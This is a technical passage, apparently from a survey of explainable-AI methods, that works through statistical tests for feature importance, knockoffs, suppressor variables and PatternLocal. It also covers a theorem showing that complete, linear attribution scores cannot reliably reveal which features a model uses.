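This p-value estimates how often an output at least as high as the real one would occur if the null hypothesis were true. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps it valid when there are few draws.

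If 20 features all have unremarkable values and the tester reports every p-value up to 0.10, about two features will get through by chance. Burns and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $i$ at which the p-value is no more than $i\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. It reports the feature at that rank and all those with smaller p-values. Here are the five smallest p-values in an invented case with 20 features and a 10% target:

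| Rank | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.025 |

The third p-value misses its cut-off, but the fourth meets its own, so the procedure reports all four features.

If only one feature matters, it has to meet the first cut-off, 0.005. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, so the tester needs at least 199 draws per feature, or 3,980 queries for all 20. If five features matter and all have the minimum p-value, the cut-off is 0.025 and 39 draws are enough, but the tester can't know this beforehand. For an X-ray with 100 patches, the tester would need 999 draws per patch, or 99,900 queries.

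Even with 199 draws, the test will miss a lone important feature if a single replacement matches the real output, because that match raises the p-value to 0.010. If each replacement has a 0.2% chance of matching, this will happen about a third of the time. With 1,999 draws, the test would find the feature about 99% of the time, but it would need 39,980 queries.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) saves queries by stopping tests early. Each test starts with a wealth of 1, bets part of it against the null hypothesis in each round, and rejects the hypothesis if the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a single test at the 5% level. Wealth that grows by half in every round reaches 20 in eight rounds, so an obvious case is settled quickly. However, these tests are for concepts such as "stripes", not patches, and they use the model's internal representation of the image.

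### The One-Shot Feature Test

For images and text, each replacement has to come from a large generative model, and Burns and colleagues considered thousands of draws per feature impractical. Their faster test draws one replacement per feature and records how much the output falls:

$$z_i = f(x) - f(\tilde x_i, x_{-i})$$

If there is nothing special about the feature's real value, $z_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The test looks for a threshold $z^*$ at which

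$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \le -z^*\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge z^*\}} \le \alpha$$

and reports every feature with $z_i \ge z^*$. For example, suppose that replacing a patch lowers the output by at least 0.10 for 12 patches and never raises it by that much. The ratio is 1/12, or 8%, and a test with a 10% target reports all 12. If one replacement had raised the output by 0.10, the ratio would be 2/12, and the test would need a different threshold or report nothing.

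This takes only 21 queries for 20 features, including one for the original input. But the numerator of the fraction is never less than 1, so the denominator must be at least five features for a 20% target, ten for 10% and 20 for 5%. If a classifier relies on four patches, the test will report none of them at any of these targets, however far the output falls when each one is replaced.

Pooling many inputs gets around the minimum. Burns and colleagues tested 222 hand-picked patches from 50 photographs together, with a 20% target for the share of false positives, and reported 72 of the patches as important. The target applies to the whole collection, so the share of false positives in the explanation of any one photograph could be much higher.

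### Surprise and influence

A model can depend on a feature even when that feature's value is unsurprising. The earlier model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. At the input $(1,1)$, the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is 0.9. About 41% of plausible replacements for $x_1$ are at least 1, so its p-value is about 0.41 and the test doesn't report it, even though $x_1$ alone determines the output. At $(1,-1)$, fewer than one replacement in 100,000 would reach 1, so the same value of $x_1$ is highly significant.

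The ignored feature $x_2$ gets no credit in either case, because redrawing it never changes the output. Every replacement therefore ties with the real value, and the p-value is 1. SHAP with conditional replacement gave $x_2$ a score of 0.45. The randomization test avoids this because it always keeps the real $x_1$.

The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the model returned $0.001x_1$ instead of $x_1$, each comparison between the real output and a replacement would have the same result, so the p-value would not change. A tester should therefore report how much the output changed as well. The one-shot test is less affected because it compares the sizes of the changes.

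If the model is deterministic and the replacements are realistic, neither test can report a feature the model ignores, even without a correction for multiple testing. The correction's 10% target instead limits the share of reported features whose real values were no more remarkable than their replacements. The correction is more useful for models with random outputs, such as most chatbots, because their output can change by chance even when the feature makes no difference.

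*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) shows that the randomization test is a special case of a broader family of tests in which the tester can leave any set of features unknown. The randomization test keeps every feature except the one being tested at its real value. This makes the real output a single fixed number, but the test can miss features that back each other up, like the shadows on both lungs.

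The same issue complicates the best-known example from Burns and colleagues, a photograph of two impalas. LIME selected the left impala as important, and the one-shot test selected the right one. Replacing the right impala with background made the predicted probability of "impala" drop sharply, while replacing the left one barely changed it. Burns and colleagues suggest that LIME had selected a feature the model didn't use. The right impala clearly matters more, but it may have been enough by itself to keep the probability high when the left one was replaced. To find out whether the model also used the left impala, a tester would have to replace both and compare the result with replacing only the right one.

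### How the tests performed

Burns and colleagues checked the error rates on artificial data. Each feature had a 30% chance of coming from a normal distribution with a mean of 4. Otherwise it came from the ordinary distribution, which had a mean of 0 or, in the correlated version, a mean that depended on the earlier features. Replacement values always came from the ordinary distribution. The first model was a neural network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The second took 100 features in 50 pairs, and its output rose whenever both features in a pair were at least 3 in absolute value.

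The table gives the false discovery rate and the power, which is the share of important features that the test found. The target false discovery rate was 20%, and the randomization test used 100 draws per feature.

| Features | Model | Randomization test: error / power | One-shot test: error / power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pairs | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.006 / 0.836 |
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.212 / 0.962 |
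| Correlated | Pairs | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.073 / 0.025 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 / 0.716 | 0.142 / 0.611 |

The error rate exceeded the target only once, and only slightly. In the third row, however, it was low because the tests found almost nothing. This was probably because correlated features often had large values anyway, so the replacement value passed the model's threshold just as the real one had.

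The randomization test may have done badly in the first row because it used too few draws. Its smallest possible p-value was 1/101, and with 100 features the correction requires at least five p-values that small before any feature can be reported. The average input had only about six features that could produce a p-value that small, so if Burns and colleagues corrected each input separately, the test would have reported no features for many inputs.

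Burns and colleagues also compared the tests with LIME, SHAP and L2X, a method that learns to select a fixed number of informative features. For the neural network, they added three methods that use gradients or other internal information. None of these methods controls an error rate, so they gave each one the best cut-off that kept its errors below the target. A real user couldn't know this cut-off. Both new tests still found more of the important features in most settings. The exception was the neural network with independent features, where the best of the other methods were about as good.

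The comparison favours the new tests because it uses their definition of importance. A feature counted as important only if its value came from the distribution with a mean of 4, yet the neural network used all 25 features on every input. If LIME marked a feature as important when its value was ordinary, this counted as a false positive even though the network had used the feature. The results show that the tests are good at finding unusual values that affect the output, but not that LIME or SHAP marks more features that the network ignores as important than the tests do.

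### What the guarantee requires

As with other ways of masking, the replacements have to be realistic. For one photograph, Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, gave "airship" a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship cut this to 0.052. Replacing a patch of empty sky cut it to 0.811, because the generative model had filled the patch with something unrealistic. The one-shot test therefore reported the sky as important. The error target does not cover this mistake, because the test defines importance relative to the replacements it uses. The user can at least look at the replacement and see what went wrong.

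Small shifts in the position of the patches also changed the results. When Burns and colleagues shifted the patches diagonally by one pixel, any two runs had in common about 75% of the patches that either reported.

Replacements can also be too similar to the real values. If they followed exactly the same distribution, at most 5% of inputs would give a p-value of 0.05 or less for any feature, however heavily the model relied on it. A useful replacement has to be plausible but lack what the tester is asking about, such as background in place of an impala. Someone has to decide what the replacements should lack in each application, and that decision affects which features the test can find.

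The Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple testing works if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. The tests for one input may not meet this condition, because they all use the same real output and often involve correlated features. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction works under any dependence. With 20 features and a 10% target, it lowers the cut-off for a lone feature from 0.005 to about 0.0014, which raises the minimum number of queries from 3,980 to 14,380.

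The proof for the one-shot test requires the $z_i$ to be independent. When the tester pools independent inputs with up to $N$ features each, Burns and colleagues prove a looser limit of $N\alpha$. Their 50 photographs had 222 patches, so at least one photograph had five or more, and the limit at a 20% target was at least 100%. The evidence that the error rate for the pooled photographs was near 20% therefore comes from the simulations rather than this proof.

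### Knockoffs test what predicts the label

The one-shot test takes its threshold from knockoffs, a method for finding which features in a dataset help to predict a label. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced the method for linear regression. Without using the label, Barber and Candès build a fake copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. They then fit one model to the originals and copies together and compare each original's importance score with its copy's. If a feature doesn't help to predict the label, it and its copy are equally likely to have the higher score. The number of copies that score much higher than their originals therefore indicates how many originals score much higher than their copies by luck.

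Their stricter version adds 1 to the top of the fraction, as the one-shot test does. Without the added 1, the method controls only an approximation of the false discovery rate, which is less accurate when few features are selected. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extended knockoffs to any relationship between features and label, if the tester knows the features' distribution. According to *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018), errors in estimating that distribution raise the false discovery rate in proportion to their size.

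Knockoffs test whether a feature and the label are independent once all the other features are known. This test isn't useful for studying a model if the model's output simply replaces the label. A neural network's output is a fixed function of all its inputs, and changing any of them usually changes the output at least slightly. Burns and colleagues point out that the null hypothesis would then be false for every feature, so they test for surprise instead.

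Knockoffs run on the real label should select a watermark that helps to predict pneumonia, even if the classifier ignores it. *Discovering Conditionally Salient Features with Statistical Guarantees* (Gimenez and Zou, 2019) adapts knockoffs to find which features matter in one region of the data. This is closer to explaining a single case, but it still finds features that matter for the label rather than the classifier's output.

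Recent work on deep networks has the same limit. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, train a network on the original features and their copies, and measure how strong a penalty it takes to push each weight to zero. Their threshold leaves out the extra 1. In their simulations with a 10% target, the average error rate was as high as 29% for some versions of the method. They say the results don't guarantee exact control.

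Sawaya (2025), *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, proves that a method using gradients instead of knockoffs approximately controls the false discovery rate. The proof covers networks of any depth whose first layer is fully connected, and the approximation improves as the number of features grows. But it relies on a strong symmetry assumption that rules out many kinds of correlation between features, and it doesn't guarantee that the method will find the features that matter. This method and the knockoff method both train their own networks, so neither can test a finished model that can only be queried.

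Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many components, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Enkhbayar tested which of the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, helped to predict whether a movie review was positive. With the target share of false positives set at 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

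If the guarantee held, at most about 13 of these would be false positives on average. But Enkhbayar built the copies as if the latents followed a normal distribution, which poorly matches values that are often zero. One of the top ten latents was active on only 5% of the inputs. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious. The method can't support this, because it doesn't limit false negatives, only false positives.

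Enkhbayar acknowledges that an association with the label doesn't show that a latent has a causal role. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found that association can be a poor guide to causal effect in four language models. They switched off latents one at a time and compared the change in the model's output with two predictions. Among the latents that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how the latent and the output varied together were right in only 17% to 35%, counting a prediction of no change as wrong.

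In one example, which the researchers chose after seeing the overall results, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An association-based method with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction had selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

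## What if the model responds to a feature that carries no information about the target?

Guo, Li and Chen found latents that were associated with a task but barely affected the output. Conversely, a model can respond strongly to a feature that has no association with the target, and doing so can be correct.

Suppose a sensor measures a signal $s$ that a model has to predict, but the reading also contains interference $d$. A second sensor picks up only the interference:

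$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The signal and the interference are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With only $x_2$, the best prediction is 0, and the mean squared error is 1. With only $x_1$, the best prediction is $x_1/2$, and the error is 0.5. With both, $x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$ exactly, and the error is 0. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, meaning that it carries no information about the target by itself but cancels noise in an informative feature.

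Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test despite the doctor's instructions, and the reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, $C$ is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is independent of $C$. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% if $C$ is 30, 21% if it is 60, and 0.2% if it is 90, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading. An attribution for a patient with $C = 90$ would show that breakfast lowered the predicted risk. This correctly describes the model, but a reader could easily conclude that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

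Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, yet a model would still need age because normal blood pressure depends on it. According to *XAI-TRIS* (2023), parts of the background that show the general lighting could play this role in photographs.

However, suppression may not be the main reason features in photographs get undeserved credit. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the watermark received extra credit even in models trained without watermarks, which could not have learned to subtract it from the parts of an animal it covers. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

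### Perturbation confirms the credit

For the input $(3, 2)$, the signal is 1, the interference is 2, and the output is 1. Changing $x_2$ to 1 raises the output to 2. The altered input is ordinary, since the sensors would read $(3, 1)$ with a signal of 2 and interference of 1, so a realism check gives no reason to reject the credit given to $x_2$.

Other tests also give $x_2$ credit. Shuffling the values of $x_2$ among the cases raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, while shuffling $x_1$ raises it to 4. With independent replacement, the Shapley values are 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. Conditional replacement gives 1.25 and −0.25, so it reduces the suppressor's credit without removing it.

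Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that explanation methods give to two features with correlated noise. Only the first feature differs between the classes; the second is the suppressor. The classifier they used has the lowest possible error. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, their formulas give the suppressor a weight 1.01 times the size of the informative feature's. Shuffling the suppressor raises the squared error by 0.51, compared with 1.91 for the informative feature. The gradient and pixel flipping, which removes features and measures the loss of performance, also assign importance to the suppressor.

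Crediting the suppressor is therefore an error only if a credited feature must carry information about the target. More queries or a better-chosen perturbation strength won't remove this credit, because the tests already measure the model's response correctly. To drop the suppressor, an explainer needs information from outside the model.

### The Pattern transformation

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, build on a method for linear models called Pattern, which Haufe and other colleagues proposed in 2014. Pattern multiplies the model's weights $w$ by the covariance matrix of the features, $\Sigma$. For the two sensors,

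$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the suppressor's credit disappears. Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. The output here is $s$, which doesn't vary with the interference, so $x_2$ gets zero.

C-LIME's score is also the covariance between a feature and the output, divided by the noise variance. But C-LIME adds independent noise of equal variance to every feature, so the noise's covariance matrix is $\sigma^2 I$, and multiplying the weights by it only rescales them. Pattern removes the suppressor because it uses the correlation between the sensors in real data, which independent artificial noise doesn't contain, however much is added.

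The same correlations can give credit to a feature the model ignores. The earlier model that returns $x_1$, with a correlation of 0.9 between its two features, shows this:

| Model | Feature | Weight | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_2$ is interference | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| | $x_2$ | −1 | 0 |
| $x_1$, correlation 0.9 | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| | $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |

As an explanation of what the model responds to, Pattern is wrong about $x_2$ in both cases. It leaves out $x_2$ for the first model, which uses it, and attributes importance to $x_2$ for the second model, which does not.

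The zero also depends on the model cancelling the interference exactly. Suppose the same model runs at a site where the interference reaches the first sensor at half strength, so that $x_1 = s + 0.5d$. The model now subtracts too much and returns $s - 0.5d$. On data from that site, Pattern gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$, although $x_2$ is still independent of the target. A model whose training penalised large weights could also leave some interference in its output, even on its own training data.

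In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extended Pattern to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. They did this because even these models, which many people consider interpretable, can attribute importance to suppressors.

### PatternLocal

A neural network has no single set of weights to multiply, so Gjølbye and colleagues apply the transformation to a local surrogate. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

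1. Run LIME, Kernel SHAP or a gradient method around the input, and keep the surrogate's weights $w$.
2. Put the training cases into the same simplified form that the surrogate uses, such as the average brightness of each patch, and compute the surrogate's output $\tilde y = w^\top x$ for each.
3. Weight the training cases by their closeness to the input.
4. Regress each feature on $\tilde y$ using those weights. The slope is the feature's score.

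If the fourth step includes a ridge penalty $\lambda$, and the features and $\tilde y$ have weighted means of zero, the score is

$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\Pi(x_j, \tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}_\Pi(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where $\Pi$ means that close cases count for more. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true label because the label would explain the task and not the model.

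After the first step, PatternLocal doesn't query the model again, but it needs representative training data with enough cases near the input. Someone who can only query a commercial model would have to find a substitute dataset, and the half-strength interference shows how much that choice could matter. Each feature must also mean the same thing in every case. This is true of aligned brain scans, where a given patch always shows roughly the same part of the brain, but not of holiday photographs, where it could show anything.

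### Does the suppressor's credit really reach zero?

To show that the method works on a nonlinear problem, Gjølbye and colleagues use three features and a label:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \operatorname{sign}(s_1 s_2)$$

The label depends on whether the two signals have the same sign, so this is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, where $x_3$ is a suppressor. Up to a common factor, the gradient of a smooth version of this classifier is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$, so $x_3$ normally gets a nonzero weight. At an input with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the weights are $(1, 2, 1)$, and the suppressor gets 25% of the total.

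Gjølbye and colleagues derive a PatternLocal score of exactly zero for $x_3$ under any local kernel that depends only on distance. But their derivation uses the ordinary covariances of the data, whereas the method calls for kernel-weighted ones. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are normal with a variance of 1, the ordinary calculation is

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

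The variance of $\tilde y$ is 5, so the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.

Now weight the cases with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, $e^{-\|x - x_\star\|^2/2}$, where $x_\star$ is the input to explain. A normal density multiplied by this kernel is still normal in shape, and its inverse covariance is $\Sigma^{-1} + I$. The weighted covariance matrix is therefore

$$\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + I\right]^{-1} = \frac{1}{12}\begin{pmatrix} 7 & -1 & 2 \\ -1 & 7 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

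Multiplying by the weights gives $(7, 11, 2)/12$. The weighted variance of $\tilde y$ is $(7 + 2\cdot 11 + 2)/12 = 31/12$, so with no ridge penalty the scores are

$$a = \tfrac{1}{31}(7, 11, 2) \approx (0.23,\; 0.35,\; 0.06)$$

The suppressor's share falls from 25% to 10% but does not reach zero, for a reason visible in the bottom row of the matrix. In the full data, $x_3$ has covariances of 1, −1 and 1 with the three features, and $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$. The kernel changes these covariances to $2/12$, $-2/12$ and $4/12$, so the terms no longer cancel.

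For other widths $\tau$, the matrix to invert is $\Sigma^{-1} + I/\tau^2$:

| Kernel width | Suppressor's share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 1% |

The suppressor's share of the credit reaches zero only as the kernel widens to cover the whole dataset. With a very narrow kernel, it returns to 25%, because the nearby cases scatter almost equally in every direction and resemble C-LIME's artificial noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also simulated this example, and the suppressor's credit was almost zero, as it would be with a wide kernel.

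A wide kernel also creates a problem, because the surrogate fits the model only near the input. At a distant case with $s_1 = -2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the classifier's product is 2, as it is at the original input, but the linear approximation gives −6. With a wide kernel, PatternLocal would use such cases to assign credit to features. A user can give the surrogate a narrow neighbourhood and the regression a wide one, but the regression then describes the surrogate where it no longer resembles the model.

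### Results on images

*XAI-TRIS* is a benchmark for false-positive attributions. Its images show Tetris shapes on a noisy background, so the informative pixels are known in advance. Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each version of the task. In the linear version, the two classes have different shapes in different corners. In the XOR version, both shapes appear, each either bright or dark, and the class depends on whether their brightness matches. In the third version, the shapes vary in position and rotation. Half of the tests used independent noise for each pixel. The other half used smoothed noise, which neighbouring pixels share, so a model can use background pixels to remove noise from the pixels of a shape.

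PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR task and on the task with moving shapes. But with moving shapes and smoothed noise, two edge-detection filters that don't use the model did as well or better. In another XOR test, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal stayed stable while the other methods got worse, which is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces the importance assigned to suppressors.

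But PatternLocal also did better than LIME with independent noise, where there are no suppressors to remove, so part of its advantage must come from something else. One likely source is the training data, which show where the shapes usually appear when their positions are fixed.

The tuning also favoured PatternLocal, which had four settings to adjust, while LIME had one and several other methods had none. Gjølbye and colleagues searched for the settings that brought each method's maps closest to the known answer on validation images. A user with a real model can't do this because they have no known answer to tune against.

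The second benchmark has 7,500 brain scan slices with three to five artificial lesions each, and the classifier has to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how much of the credit fell outside the lesions and how far the credit would have to move to match them, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. They scored the complete maps first, then only the parts with a score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

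| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Credit outside lesions, whole map | Credit outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

On whole maps, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than all the gradient methods. When only patches above the threshold were counted, it had the smallest distance of any method and marked 2.5 patches per slice, compared with 4.5 for LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this comparison more realistic because people often look only at the most important patches. But 83% of PatternLocal's top credit fell outside the lesions, partly because the patches don't follow the lesions' outlines. Integrated Gradients averaged 54%, but its results varied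 greatly from slice to slice.

Gjølbye and colleagues also report physiologically plausible explanations for a model that classifies imagined movements from brain waves. Plausibility is weak evidence, because the explanations could match a physiologist's expectations without matching the model or the signal.

Both image benchmarks treat the informative pixels as the right answer. If a classifier uses background pixels to cancel noise, an explanation that credits those pixels is still counted as wrong. A good score therefore doesn't show that an explanation includes everything the model responds to.

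### Which standard should an explanation meet?

Haufe and colleagues think that crediting suppressors defeats most of the purposes people use explanations for. A doctor who sees a feature unrelated to the disease get credit may reject a sound model, and a scientist may look for a link that doesn't exist. Advice based on the explanation can also fail. In the diabetes example, a patient with a glucose reading of 130 and a carbohydrate intake of 60 has a predicted risk of 21%. The explanation describes the effect of editing the recorded intake while the glucose reading stays the same, and changing the intake to 90 this way cuts the predicted risk to 0.2%. But if the patient had really eaten that much, the glucose reading would have risen to 142, and the predicted risk would still be 21%.

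An auditor may care about that kind of edit. Suppose a clinic leaves the breakfast field blank and its software enters 0. For a patient with a reading of 130 and an actual intake of 90, the predicted risk then rises from 0.2% to more than 99.9%. An explanation that gave breakfast no credit because it has nothing to do with diabetes would hide this dangerous weakness in the model.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* supports each side with an experiment. In the first, the researchers set each loan applicant's top-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from SHAP with independent replacement, which credits only features the model uses. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug, and conditional replacement found more of the 40 than independent replacement did. The loan result concerns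 only the model's prediction, so Haufe and colleagues could reply that changing these features did not make applicants more likely to repay. Conditional replacement does not fully answer their complaint either, since it still gave the second sensor −0.25.

The data-based standard has its own problem with features that matter only in combination. In an XOR problem, each feature is independent of the label, although the two together determine it, so crediting either one would be a false positive under the statistical association property. The same applies to PatternLocal's example, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the label, just like the suppressor. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their example, the product of two independent 0/1 features, doesn't show this because each feature is correlated with the product, but XOR does.

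Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures how much a feature reveals about the target when someone sets the other features by hand instead of observing them. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit, while the glucose reading gets credit for being more informative once breakfast is known. In another simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley corrected the sign. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which is rarely available. It also explains the target rather than a particular classifier, so it can't show whether a given model relies on a watermark.

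Haufe and colleagues accept that some people, such as a developer who wants to remove unused features, need the model-based answer. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) likewise argues that explaining the model alone and explaining it together with the dependencies in the data are both valid, for different users. It also proposes a way to combine the two explanations.

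Reporting both kinds of score seems better than choosing one, because they can give different information about how a model uses a feature. Suppose a hiring test underrates one group by 5 points for reasons unrelated to job performance, and a model adds the 5 points back. Changing the recorded group changes the prediction, so a perturbation test gives group membership a nonzero score, and a regulator might suspect discrimination. If the groups perform equally well on average, the Pattern score for membership is zero, because the correction makes the average prediction the same for both. The perturbation score shows that the model uses a protected attribute, which may be illegal whatever the reason. The Pattern score suggests that the model uses the attribute to correct the test, but confirming that requires job performance data for each group.

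## Can attribution scores alone show which features a model uses?

A regulator can test the hiring model by changing the recorded group and checking whether the prediction changes, but most readers of an explanation never query the model. They see a list of scores and assume that the model uses the features with high scores and ignores those with scores near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for rich classes of models, such as large neural networks, this inference can have no better guarantee of being right than guessing. Their proof covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

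Completeness, the property described earlier for Integrated Gradients, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output for the baseline, or minus its average output if the baseline is a whole dataset. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. In symbols,

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)], \qquad f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_j(f) = \phi_j(f_j)$$

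If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal $f(x)$ minus the average output, so every complete method gives the same score.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose the only feature is the brightness of a watermark, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the data. The X-ray to explain has a brightness of 0.8. Here are the outputs of two classifiers, which follow straight lines between the listed points:

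| Brightness | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Within 0.2 of the present brightness, A's output is flat while B's rises from 0.30 to 0.70. But both outputs average 0.38, so the watermark's score is 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12 in both. The scores match because A's output changes at low brightness, where B's is flat.

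Now suppose a reader wants to know whether small changes in brightness affect the output, and flags the watermark with probability $h$ when its score is 0.12. With a fixed cut-off, $h$ is 0 or 1. The reader has to treat A and B alike, although flagging B is right and flagging A is wrong. Therefore

$$\text{sensitivity} \le h, \qquad \text{specificity} \le 1-h, \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

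Sensitivity and specificity here are the lowest values across all models in the class. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 50% for both, which reaches the limit.

The general proof works the same way for any two kinds of behaviour near the input. It fixes the model's behaviour there, then chooses the slope of a line further away so that the score equals any desired number. The scores of other features don't help, because both models can be chosen not to depend on those features, which then score zero.

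The sign of a score is no more reliable. If A's output started at 0.90 instead of 0.10 at zero brightness and fell in a straight line to 0.50 at brightness 0.6, the score would be −0.12, even though A's output near the input would be unchanged. The construction also works for two models when one's output rises near the input and the other's falls. A loan applicant therefore can't safely infer from a positive score for income that earning more would help.

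Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement always give an unused variable a score of zero, so an exact score of 0.12 shows that the output depends on brightness somewhere. Classifier A uses the watermark, but not within 0.2 of this X-ray. The theorem therefore matters mainly for claims about a model's behavior near one input, and for scores of zero. For example, if a classifier's output equals the brightness, the score at a brightness of 0.5 is zero even though every change in brightness changes the output.

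Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their proof doesn't apply directly to a criterion that is either on or off, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values. But a Shapley value is an average, so positive and negative effects can still cancel.

### What the theorem assumes

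The theorem requires the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood in question, and one distant training example is enough. It also requires a class of models that can combine any chosen behaviour near the input with straight lines elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can do this because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

In a linear model, the score of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average. The slope is the same everywhere, so a reader who knows the distance can recover the weight and tell whether the model uses the feature, unless the distance is zero. For nonlinear models, limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough. A and B meet such a limit, since neither ever changes faster than the brightness does, but their scores still don't show which features they use.

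This worst-case result shows that no rule based on the scores works for every model in the class, but it doesn't show how often a rule fails on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case, using the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n = 2$ and an input of 1, the slope is positive when $a$ is above ½. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square between ½ and 1, the score is positive only when $a$ is above a threshold greater than 2. The score and the slope then have opposite signs in 29% to 31% of cases. The proof requires the baseline to average zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition.

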